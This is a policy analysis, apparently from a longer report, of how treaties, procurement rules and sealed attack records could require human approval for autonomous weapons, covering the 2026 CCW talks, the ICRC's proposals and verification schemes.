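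OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the government acted against Anthropic. The published terms bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This excludes very little, because neither the law of war nor the Pentagon's directive requires a human decision on every target. Another term, which probably matters more, is that OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, so they run in data centres and not on the weapon. Horowitz thinks this distinction is useful, because a weapon that has lost its communications link cannot use a model in a data centre.

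Keeping the model in the cloud is only a partial safeguard. A cloud model could not fly the munition once jamming cut the connection, but before launch it could still choose the search area, write the target list and summarise the intelligence, which is the danger Davidovic sees in AI agents. A company that cares about keeping the decision human would have to limit those uses too.

### Does refusal change what gets built?

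Maven continued after Google left. Other contractors carried on the work, and the US armed forces used Palantir's version against Iran. The drones at Zaporizhzhia did not need a frontier laboratory. Ruberry reports that Nvidia does not sell its minicomputers in Russia, but that they are available there through resale. If sanctions cannot keep a chip out of a Russian drone, a company's terms of use will not keep out a small image classifier, because thousands of engineers could train one.

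Even a company that refuses to do weapons work may find its product used for it. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) describes an Anthropic report on Russian operators who hand whole espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents. A company can detect some of these users and close their accounts, but not if they run a downloaded model on their own computers.

A refusal has more force when the buyer has few alternatives. Only a few companies make the strongest language models, so if all of them insisted on human approval of each target, the Pentagon would have to negotiate or wait. In February 2026 they did not act together, and a competitor signed within hours. A single refusal can still make the terms public and give employees at other companies something specific to ask for. But it also means that engineers who care about human control will not help design the operator's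 screen.

Schneider asks how far a supplier can rely on the Pentagon's rules if its leaders might ignore them. Horowitz replies that someone with that fear has a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, whether or not the product is autonomous. He is right about that, but a supplier with moderate doubts could sell to the Pentagon and build the approval step into the hardware, so that an order to remove it would take at least some work to carry out.

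In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, a paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that governments will start wars more readily when machines replace soldiers, because fewer of their own people die. Strong states could then have more small clashes, which might escalate. The researchers also warn that AI's military value could lead governments to restrict research on national security grounds, harming the free exchange of ideas on which the field depends.

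The second warning is plausible because much of the work is dual-use. A rescue service or a weapons maker could use a paper on recognising small objects in aerial pictures. Governments already restrict exports of advanced chips, and they could restrict papers too. That risk gives AI researchers a selfish reason to support limits on these weapons, which may persuade some who are unmoved by the moral argument.

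But requiring human approval would not remove either danger. A weapon that needs approval keeps its operator as far from the fighting as an unsupervised weapon keeps its commander, so it makes going to war almost as easy politically. Militaries also have just as much reason to keep its classifier secret. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give a reason to limit how many such weapons states build, and an approval requirement does that only indirectly, through the number of operators it requires.

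Engineers and funders who want to preserve human approval may do more by choosing their projects carefully than by refusing all weapons work. Better classifiers and flight software improve all three versions of the munition, but compressed images, displays that draw attention to the surroundings, and fuses that need a fresh human signature are of little use in a weapon that attacks without human approval. An army whose munitions already have these features can no longer argue that approval is technically impossible.

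## Writing the requirement into a treaty

Engineers can build an approval step into a munition, but only a legal rule can oblige an army to buy that version and use it. Drafters can choose among four main wordings, which treat the three versions of the radar-hunting munition differently. In the table, "legal" means only that the wording allows the weapon; each attack would still have to comply with IHL.

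| Wording | Approval version | Veto version | Unsupervised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must approve every attack | Legal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Meaningful human control | Legal if the operator has enough information and time | Probably illegal with 15 seconds | Probably illegal over a large area |
| Control and human judgment (the Geneva text) | Legal | Legal | Legal if the commander's earlier choices count as control |
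| Red Cross model | Legal | Legal against radars, within limits | Doubtful, because nobody can intervene |

### Approval of every attack

The strictest wording turns the human in the loop into a prohibition. It might read:

> It is prohibited to attack with a weapon that selects targets from sensor data, unless a person has identified the particular target and commanded the attack on it.

Without the words "the particular target", a commander could claim to have identified "the enemy's radars" and launch the unsupervised version. The wording also avoids the dispute about whether a two-hour search is one attack or several, because the person must approve each target.

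An anti-vehicle mine selects its targets by weight and nobody approves the explosion, so this sentence would ban all such mines, which existing treaties only restrict. It would also ban the Phalanx in automatic mode, unless the treaty included a narrow exception for missile defence.

The sentence doesn't limit the age of the approval either. An officer could approve a strike on a radar based on a picture taken yesterday, before the ambulances arrived. A limit of a few minutes would suit a mobile radar but be needlessly strict for a bunker in an empty desert. A better condition might be that the person's information is recent enough to show who is near the target.

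The drafter would also have to choose between banning the use of a weapon and banning its possession. Only a ban on possessing any weapon capable of unapproved attacks would stop an army from keeping a munition that could attack without human approval after a change to one software setting. Finally, the sentence requires a command but not an informed one, so the drafter would have to add the conditions for a real decision, such as enough time and the authority to refuse.

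### Meaningful human control

The group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted to know what kind of control it meant. The group's premises were that nobody should accept a machine that applies force without human control, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them doesn't have enough control.

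In a 2016 paper for the Geneva talks, Richard Moyes of Article 36 listed four elements of meaningful control:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context
- timely human judgement and action, with the possibility of intervening in time
- accountability to a certain standard

Article 36 ties this control to individual attacks, so that an army cannot make one decision at the start of a long search and treat everything that follows as a single attack.

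The approval version meets these conditions if the operator sees the surroundings and has time to think, but not if the operator approves 80 targets an hour from cropped pictures. The veto version probably fails the timeliness condition. The unsupervised version has the weakest case, but the wording does not clearly exclude it. A commander who sends it over one square kilometre of monitored desert for ten minutes knows the context quite well. It is much harder to claim this of a commander who sends it over 100 square kilometres for two hours.

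This wording therefore covers the operator who approves everything, which a bare approval rule misses, but it doesn't guarantee that a person decides on each target. Its vagueness is partly deliberate. Moyes preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" because "meaningful" states a general principle, whereas what is appropriate changes with the context. Governments were supposed to agree on the principle first and then negotiate its content.

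The content of "meaningful human control" has changed little over the years. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), from the German parliament's research service, lists criteria for meaningful or effective control: information about the system and an understanding of it, predictability, monitoring, an effective means of intervening, and someone to hold responsible. This is close to Moyes's list but puts more emphasis on intervention. The phrase also remains the main slogan of those who want a treaty. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the third day of the November review conference, urges states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

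### The text from Geneva

Diplomats in the GGE on LAWS worked for a long time with another phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which was still in the group's December 2025 draft. The phrase combines "judgement", the Pentagon's preferred word, with "control", the campaigners' word. "Context-appropriate" lets the human role vary with the weapon and the situation.

In 2025 the group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, asked delegations what they meant by the phrase. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that he asked whether complying with IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether the phrase allowed for people sometimes exercising control more indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. He also asked which circumstances should determine how much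 control is needed, and when.

If IHL always requires direct control, the unsupervised munition is illegal even in an empty desert. If indirect control can be enough, the commander's choice of area, hours and target profile may satisfy the rule. Delegations were still debating the meaning of the term that September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

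Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* says that in den Bosch moved the phrase within the draft in January 2026, from the paragraphs on existing IHL to the obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move suggested that human control would be a new duty and not a restatement of old ones. Turkey rejected that reading on the last day of the talks, when its delegate said, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL".

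The elements that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 contain a requirement on the human role, which In den Bosch described a week later at the preparatory meeting for the review conference (recorded in another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The elements require control and human judgment "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict", and specify how people exercise them. Italy's delegate told the same meeting that people may exercise them "directly or indirectly". Neither he nor the American delegate used the word "context-appropriate" when describing the agreed text.

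The elements do not require a human in the loop. The group describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that engages targets "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A rule that a person must approve each attack would therefore ban every such weapon, whereas the elements mostly regulate their use. If control can be indirect, the commander of the unsupervised munition can claim to have exercised it before launch. Turkey stated for the record that the text does not require "constant direct human control". That is one government's interpretation, but neither the Italian nor the American account contradicts it.

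An earlier draft, from July, was more demanding. Its paragraph on human judgement and control listed four specific measures, and the ICRC warned in August that this detail "must not be lost". Human Rights Watch (2026) also asked governments to keep the paragraph. At the preparatory meeting, Panama regretted that the final report lacked some of the practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. France listed other omissions, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters.

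Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the report leaves out some of the progress made in the talks but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. That is a reasonable view, though the text as a final rule would not satisfy people who want a person to look at the radar before the munition strikes.

The description of the weapons is also unclear. It covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", where earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". In den Bosch said the new words meant much the same. Aurel Sari doubts this in EJIL: Talk!, because sensors, software and weapons in a network can work together even if no one designed them as one system, and the combination may change from one attack to the next. Drafters who want to require a human decision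 in such a network have to specify where it belongs, because the description does not identify a single machine to which the requirement would apply.

### The Red Cross model

Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict. For all others, it wants limits on targets, area, duration and scale. It also wants a person to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time, but does not ask for a person to approve every attack.

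The July draft already prohibited the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supplied wording for two other parts of the model that the draft left out. One new paragraph would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile otherwise represents people. That wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines.

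The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". A tank, a warship or a military radar is military by nature and remains so. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning is a military objective only while the army uses it. By the afternoon it may be carrying civilians again, and a weapon with "bus" in its target profile cannot detect the change. Under this restriction, an army could use the radar-hunting munition against an air-defence radar, but not against an airport's civilian radar that the enemy was using temporarily.

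Both the veto and the unsupervised versions pass these two tests. The ban on unpredictable effects would allow a search over desert under surveillance, but probably not over a town where the commander doesn't know what is beside the radars. The unsupervised version would have more trouble meeting the demand for timely intervention because it has no operator to switch it off. A veto version with a longer delay, a smaller search area and a reliable link would fit the ICRC model.

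The ICRC model would in effect require a human in the loop for attacks on people, as an approval rule would, but not for attacks on equipment. Its ban covers a munition that attacks a soldier unless someone stops it, but not one that finds a soldier and waits for a person to command the attack, because the second is not autonomous by the ICRC's definition. A munition that could be switched between the two modes would be a problem for this model too.

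The ICRC's reasons for treating people separately are mostly practical. It has difficulty imagining realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers at significant risk. It also expects police forces, criminals and terrorists to acquire the weapons. An enemy who walks in to surrender fits the target profile even in a fenced and mined border strip, where a government might argue that only an enemy would be in the area its automatic guns cover.

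The harder objection is that the rule protects a soldier on foot but not the crew inside the radar vehicle. The ICRC can defend this distinction on the grounds that a machine recognises a radar more reliably than it recognises surrender. But the ICRC's law blog post of 3 December 2026, which calls for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, is titled *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, and that principle would protect the crew too. Applying it without exceptions requires the approval rule.

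### What the review conference decided

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. It was due to end on 20 November but ran into Saturday the 21st. The GGE had recommended that the conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two proposed timetables for a treaty. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end.

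The conference kept Schialer's two-year timeline but did not commit to a protocol. According to Jurist, the GGE will draft an instrument in that time and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The 2027 sessions are set for March and August.

This goes further than the previous mandate, which let the group formulate only "elements". Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots considered the mandate diluted. They are right that two more years of drafting may end without binding anyone. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by 2026, but in den Bosch already expected governments to miss that deadline when ThePrint quoted him in March.

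| Government | What it wanted next | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A multi-year mandate, with more annual sessions and expert subgroups | Non-binding |
| Russia | More discussion in the GGE | No new restrictions or prohibitions |
| China | A mandate that every party can accept | Supports developing rules within the CCW |
| Britain | A mandate that builds on the agreed elements | Left open |
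| France | Negotiations, or a weaker mandate if consensus required it | Open to a binding instrument |
| Germany | Work on the agreed elements within the CCW | A ban on weapons wholly beyond human control and rules for the rest, an approach it shares with France |
| Peru (Schialer's draft) | Negotiations in 2027 and 2028 | Binding protocol |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiations in 2027 | Binding protocol |

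These governments disagree about the human role as well as legal form. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with IHL but that each state should choose the "forms and methods". Under that approach, Russia could decide that loading a target profile into a drone is enough control. The United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment as a critical advance and described them as a way to uphold compliance with IHL. On that view, a person is needed where their involvement helps the army obey the law. Austria said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons.

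China has called for a ban since 2018, but only on weapons so extreme that the unsupervised munition would not count, so its support for new rules is little evidence of its position on human approval. India falls between the camps. It wanted the conference to endorse the elements and give the group enough time, and it wanted to use the meetings partly to compare how governments apply the elements at home. It also warned against stigmatising new technology.

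### What the counts of states measure

Campaigners and journalists cite several numbers as support for a treaty, and they range from 42 to 163.

| Number | What these states did |
|---|---|
| 163 | Voted for a UN General Assembly resolution in committee on 29 October 2026 |
| 128 | Belong to the CCW, whose expert group adopted the elements by consensus |
| 98 | Support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, by a campaign's count |
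| More than 70 | Said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text |
| 42 | Made a joint statement to that effect in September 2025 |

The UN vote has the largest count of supporting states, but it is the weakest commitment because a General Assembly resolution does not oblige any state to sign a treaty. The previous year's resolution, which 156 states supported, called on the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots (2025) quotes it. A government can vote for that and still object to every draft later.

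The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published midway through the review conference. It includes governments that are merely open to negotiating, yet at least 65 of the 163 states that voted for the UN resolution are not among them. The count of more than 70 is narrower still, because those governments have accepted a specific text as the basis for talks. In August, 66 of those governments were parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

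The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) announced that the 128 parties had agreed on the elements. Those parties include Russia, which wants no new restrictions, and Turkey, which opposes a binding instrument. None of the numbers is a count of governments that want a person to approve each attack, and most of the 98 could sign a treaty that allowed the unsupervised munition to be used over a desert.

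### Is existing law enough?

Russia argues that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use AI. It told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. A more general argument is that IHL works because its rules don't depend on the technology used. The duty to spare civilians applied to aircraft without a special treaty on bombing. A detailed rule about software could be out of date before enough states ratify it, and commanders who ignore the existing duties will probably ignore a new one too.

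The usual answer is that governments wrote these laws for human decisions and disagree about how they apply to machines. Austria fears a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The United States partly conceded the point in September when it said that the GGE needed more time to elaborate how existing rules apply to these weapons and when armies should review modified ones. Experts would not need several more years to explain how the law applies if that were already clear. But this answer supports only clarifying the law, which a non-binding text could do.

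Many supporters want a treaty because they want more than the law now requires. The Bundestag's researchers, like most lawyers, find that autonomous weapons do not violate international law in principle. International humanitarian law (IHL) lets an army send an unsupervised munition over an empty desert, and it may excuse the deaths of children whom nobody could have expected to be near a targeted radar. Someone who finds that acceptable has little reason to want a new treaty. But interpreting IHL more carefully would not satisfy those who think a person must decide on each killing, just as asking armies to use anti-personnel mines lawfully could not have led to a ban on them.

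Some commanders would ignore a treaty, but that objection applies equally to the Geneva Conventions. A treaty also affects what law-abiding armies buy, what their allies will help them with and what manufacturers can export. But if a weak treaty allows control to be "indirect", a government that now hesitates to use the unsupervised munition could cite the treaty as permission.

### Inside or outside the CCW

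Any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision. The United States and Russia used this power in November to prevent negotiations on a treaty, even though the treaty would have bound only the states that chose to join it.

Article 8 of the CCW allows a party to propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must call a conference to consider it. Panama raised this option at the preparatory meeting, citing a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore. The CCW has 128 parties, so a majority is 65, and 66 had already accepted the group's text as a basis for negotiations, though they might not all vote for a conference. The procedure could start talks, but governments have traditionally adopted CCW protocols by consensus, and Russia would probably block a text.

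Governments have twice gone outside the CCW to get a stronger treaty. In May 1996 its members tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons. That October Canada invited willing states to sign a ban within about a year, and 122 signed one in Ottawa in December 1997. In November 2006 CCW members failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Norway began a separate process, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. CCW members then tried to produce their own protocol on cluster munitions and gave up in 2011, partly because many supporters of the ban thought the draft too weak.

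Both treaties were negotiated quickly and had strict terms, but the largest military powers, the United States, Russia and China, joined neither. The mine ban still made the weapon disreputable, and production and trade fell sharply even among countries outside it. That effect has limits. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they fear Russia. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) reports that the remaining members of the cluster munitions treaty still meet, most recently in Laos.

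A third route is the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty by majority vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. A few days later its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Governments could do the same with an autonomous weapons text if one or two states blocked it in Geneva in 2028.

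Many governments dislike all of these alternatives. Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive. India and South Korea warn against competing sets of rules, and so does South Africa, although it wants a negotiating mandate. They have a good argument, because the CCW includes most of the states that build these weapons. A ban signed by Austria, Mexico and New Zealand would not bind Russia. Mines were also easier to ban, since everyone could see what the treaty prohibited. An autonomous munition may look exactly like one that needs human approval, which makes compliance harder to check.

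But the advantage of including the major powers depends on what they will accept. The consensus text of September 2026 allows control to be indirect. Making it binding would strengthen the rules on testing and accountability somewhat, but would do almost nothing for those who want a person to approve each strike. Supporters of that requirement are unlikely to get stricter wording within the CCW while Russia and the United States can veto it. They could get it in a treaty negotiated elsewhere, but the main producers would not be part of that treaty.

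The 1997 landmine treaty banned only mines meant for people and left anti-vehicle mines to the CCW. Willing states could likewise ban autonomous weapons that target people, using the ICRC's wording, while the GGE continues to work on weapons that attack equipment. This narrow ban would cover the weapons that frighten the public most, and armies depend on them less than on missile defences and radar-hunting munitions. Supporters could begin in 2027, or threaten to do so to get more from the GGE. The radar-hunting munition would stay with the CCW, where the present text could leave all three versions legal.

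## Checking that a human took the decision

The version of the radar-hunting munition that needs human approval and the version that attacks unsupervised can be the same machine with one software setting changed, so an inspector at the depot could not tell them apart. The inspector could confirm on a test range that the munition waits for a command, but a technician could load different software later that day.

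Arms control has often relied on things that inspectors can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no equivalent for AI, partly because researchers cannot yet explain a neural network in a way that all experts would accept. But the approval step is ordinary code outside the network, so a competent inspector could read it.

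Inspecting the weapon's software would prove very little. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, argues that armed forces would refuse such an inspection as far too intrusive, and that they could upload a different version soon after passing it. Altmann, a German physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, thinks a ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible from outside. But about 40 countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon. The remaining options are to check what a state does before it fields the munition and to examine the traces of each attack.

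### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which applies in peacetime, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The reviewer can reject the weapon or attach conditions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) argues that if the developers of an AI weapon cannot show that it is predictable, the reviewer may have to require direct human control whenever it is used. Even without a new treaty, a military lawyer could therefore insist on the version that requires human approval. The lawyer could also clear the unsupervised version for use over empty desert, where existing law allows it.

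Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires more than 170 states to review new weapons, but fewer than 20 are known to do so, according to a 2019 figure that Buchan quotes. The United States and Israel, which are not parties to the protocol, review their weapons without accepting that Article 36 binds them. States usually keep reviews secret, so the true number that conduct them may be higher, and outsiders cannot tell whether a review was careful or a formality.

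Governments have begun to compare how they review autonomous weapons. Australia convened a meeting in Geneva in March 2025 where officials described their methods, as *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records. The December 2025 Geneva draft, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), encouraged such exchanges but kept them voluntary and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It also listed reviews among the steps states should take "in addition to their legal obligations". Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that many states are already legally obliged to conduct them.

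Legal review was designed for weapons that stay the same, so it is harder to apply to systems that learn. A lawyer who approves a rifle can assume that it will fire the same way next year, but a system that keeps learning in service may no longer behave as it did when the lawyer reviewed it. If nobody can explain a classifier's good test results, they may be partly luck, and Buchan adds that an enemy might alter a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military vehicle. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues (2025) also warn of drift, meaning that performance gets worse after deployment.

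Lawyers disagree about when a changed weapon needs a new review. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service, while Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, such as modifying defensive software to attack enemy networks. Switching the munition from attacking only with approval to attacking unsupervised is a change of that kind. Retraining the classifier on pictures of a new radar is a harder case. Under the December draft, a weapon should be reviewed when a modification has "a significant impact" on how it identifies, selects or engages targets. An army can measure that impact only by running the old and new classifiers through the same tests, so it has to do much of the technical work of a review before it knows whether it needs one.

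### Certification before purchase

A buyer can demand evidence that a lawyer might never see. In a 2026 policy paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, asks Congress to make AI suppliers prove qualities such as robustness, explainability and provision for human oversight before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a "model card" listing its training data and the gaps in that data, the conditions in which engineers tested the system, its known failures and the uses for which it is not certified.

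Maven, the US targeting system, shows why such a card could help. Its image recognition had been trained mainly on data from Afghanistan, and when Russia invaded Ukraine, analysts found it little use for following refugees there until engineers added Ukrainian satellite pictures. With a model card, the analysts would have known this beforehand. For the radar-hunting munition, the card might state that nobody had tested the classifier on snow-covered vehicles.

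ARI would also require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. The group reports that people need at least about three seconds to form a minimal understanding of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. But one of the two studies it cites concerns drivers in automated cars, and noticing traffic is a simpler task than weighing two ambulances against an air operation.

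An auditor can check a time limit with a clock. ARI intends the limit to make human approval the norm, but the veto version of the munition, which gives its operator about ten usable seconds, would satisfy it. Congress would also have to bar the weapon from attacking if the time runs out without a command.

Certification is also a domestic commitment. A government's parliament and auditors can enforce it, but a rival state has no reason to trust a certificate it cannot inspect.

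### A sealed record of each attack

In 2013 two members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed to check the attack instead of the weapon. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, accept that nobody can verify that a weapon has no hidden autonomous mode. They want states to be able to prove afterwards that a person was in the loop for a particular attack. Their scheme works like this:

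1. The operator and the responsible commander each hold an identity code, perhaps in a physical key, and the weapon does not work without the codes.
2. The control station records the video and other data that the operator saw, the commands, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls.
3. The state keeps the part of this record that leads up to and includes the command to attack.
4. A "glass box", a sealed device whose design is open to everyone, stores a hash of the record and the time of the command. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different code.
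5. A second glass box on the weapon stores the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data. The control station then sends it the first code, which shows that the two were in contact.
6. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, copy the codes and check that the boxes still work.
7. If there is enough evidence to suspect an illegal attack, the organisation asks for the original record, and the state hands it over.

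Suppose the box stored the hash h at the time of the attack, and the state later produces a record R. The inspectors compute the hash of R and check two things:

H(R) = h, and time of command < time of firing

If the first check fails, someone has altered the record. If the second fails, the weapon fired before anyone commanded it to. The veto version of the munition would also fail, because its record would show that a timer ran out but would contain no command to attack.

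The state reveals little during the war, because nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash. Altmann suggests that the organisation wait some months, but not much more than a year, before asking for a record, so that the contents no longer help the enemy. Armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks, so Altmann expects the extra equipment to cost very little.

The radar-hunting munition destroys its glass box along with itself, so it needs a variant of this scheme. Altmann would have such a weapon send its data to the control station before the attack, and the station would compute and store both hashes. This is feasible because the version that requires human approval needs a working link anyway. But inspectors would lose the second box, which they could have examined separately, and all the evidence would be in one place, under the control of the army they are checking.

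Under the 2013 paper's proposal, the organisation would open a record only on suspicion. Altmann now also suggests choosing some at random. If a fraction p of attacks had no human approval and inspectors open n records at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that violations show up in the records. With 50 records, inspectors would have a 92 per cent chance of catching an army that skipped approval in 5 per cent of its attacks, but only a 39 per cent chance if it did so in 1 per cent. They would need about 230 records to have a 90 per cent chance in the 1 per cent case.

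An army could also leave an illegal attack out of the records. The scheme requires states to register their remotely operated weapons, which would help expose such omissions. An army that registered 200 munitions and has 140 left must account for the other 60. It could say that jamming brought some of them down, and in a war like the one in Ukraine that would often be true. Altmann lists other warning signs, such as reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the army has operators to control.

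### What the record can prove

A valid record is good evidence that someone with the right key commanded the attack before the weapon fired. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the command. An officer could leave a key in the console and let a script send the approvals. The hash shows only that nobody changed the record after the army sealed it, so a false record made at the moment of the attack would pass the check. Faking a record for every attack, with matching video of an operator's hands, would take some effort, though less now than in 2013 because AI can generate convincing video.

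Even an accurate record cannot prove that the person made a judgement. After the first of the two Patriot accidents in 2003, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would need a deliberate human step. In the second accident, according to ARI, an officer ordered the launchers to the ready, and the system then attacked automatically. The log would have shown a human command just before the launch, but the officer had meant only to prepare the launchers.

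Gubrud and Altmann try to prevent this through the design of the controls. They would require an unmistakable action to start each attack, and a separate one to select the target when there is any ambiguity. They also want the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. The record would not show what the operator was thinking, but it would let an investigator see whether the ambulances were in the picture and how many seconds the operator looked at it, which are among the signs of an empty approval.

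Wreckage can sometimes show that nobody approved an attack, as the missing antennas at Zaporizhzhia did. It cannot show that a human approved one, because a drone with an antenna may still have attacked by itself.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Newer proposals are for checking a weapon's configuration before it attacks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers security features in AI chips that would let states prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop "in some sense". This could reassure a rival in peacetime, when the main worry is a secret software change. It would be less useful once a war began, because a state could stop providing the proof or replace the chips with ordinary ones.

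Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a register that ties each AI system, including autonomous weapons, to an identified person or organisation. Software would check each action against machine-readable legal rules as it happened. They point out that current technical standards can show that a system had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. For the munition, the register could store a hash of the software that the lawyers reviewed, and the warhead could be designed to arm only with that version. A retrained classifier would then need a new entry, which would solve the problem of outdated reviews. But the register would enforce human approval only if someone had written that rule into it, and the state that owns the munition could still build a version that operates without checking the register.

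None of this is close to adoption. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of the Geneva talks listed measures on risk, responsibility and accountability but no inspections when he summarised the agreed elements in September 2026. Altmann thinks states could start using sealed records without a treaty, to build confidence, if they found an intermediary they all trusted to hold the codes.

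### Inspectors or stigma

Altmann models the treaty organisation on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which conducts inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has no comparable inspectorate. Its members report their stocks and what they have destroyed, pass laws to punish violations and consult each other about suspicions. Gubrud and Altmann credit much of the checking to campaigners, who publish the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor.

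| | Chemical weapons | Anti-personnel mines | Sealed attack records |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states declare | Stockpiles and certain chemical plants | Stocks and their destruction | Remotely operated weapons |
| Who checks | OPCW inspectors | Other states and campaigners | A new treaty organisation |
| What a violation leaves behind | Chemical traces | Mines and injured people | A missing or inconsistent record |

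The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem, because a factory that makes pesticides may be able to make a nerve agent, but its inspectors can take samples to find out what is in a tank. They verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles by 2023. They could not stop Syria, which joined in 2013, from using sarin in 2017, but OPCW investigators later established that the Syrian air force was responsible.

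Reporting and stigma help enforce the mine treaty because anyone who finds a mine can see that somebody broke the rule. A destroyed radar looks the same whether or not an operator approved the strike, so campaigners would have little visible evidence of a violation. A rule on human approval therefore needs records more than the mine treaty does. Campaigners could monitor a ban on autonomous weapons that target people somewhat more easily, since survivors and wreckage could at least show what kind of weapon was used.

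### Does an unverifiable rule bind only the honest?

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded that arms control for AI weapons "is currently technically unverifiable", but recommended looking for ways to verify it. Altmann explains that without verification, a side that secretly keeps the forbidden weapon may defeat a side that obeyed the rule, and a government that fears this has a reason to cheat even if it would rather comply.

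An army that cheats gains its advantage when jamming cuts the link to the munitions, because its munitions attack while the honest army's fly home. If approval depends on a software setting, the honest army can change its own setting within hours of discovering the deception, so it doesn't stay behind for long. Building approval into the fuse makes the promise more credible but slows that response. States that trust each other least would want the enemy's munitions to have approval built into the fuse, while keeping it as a software setting in their own.

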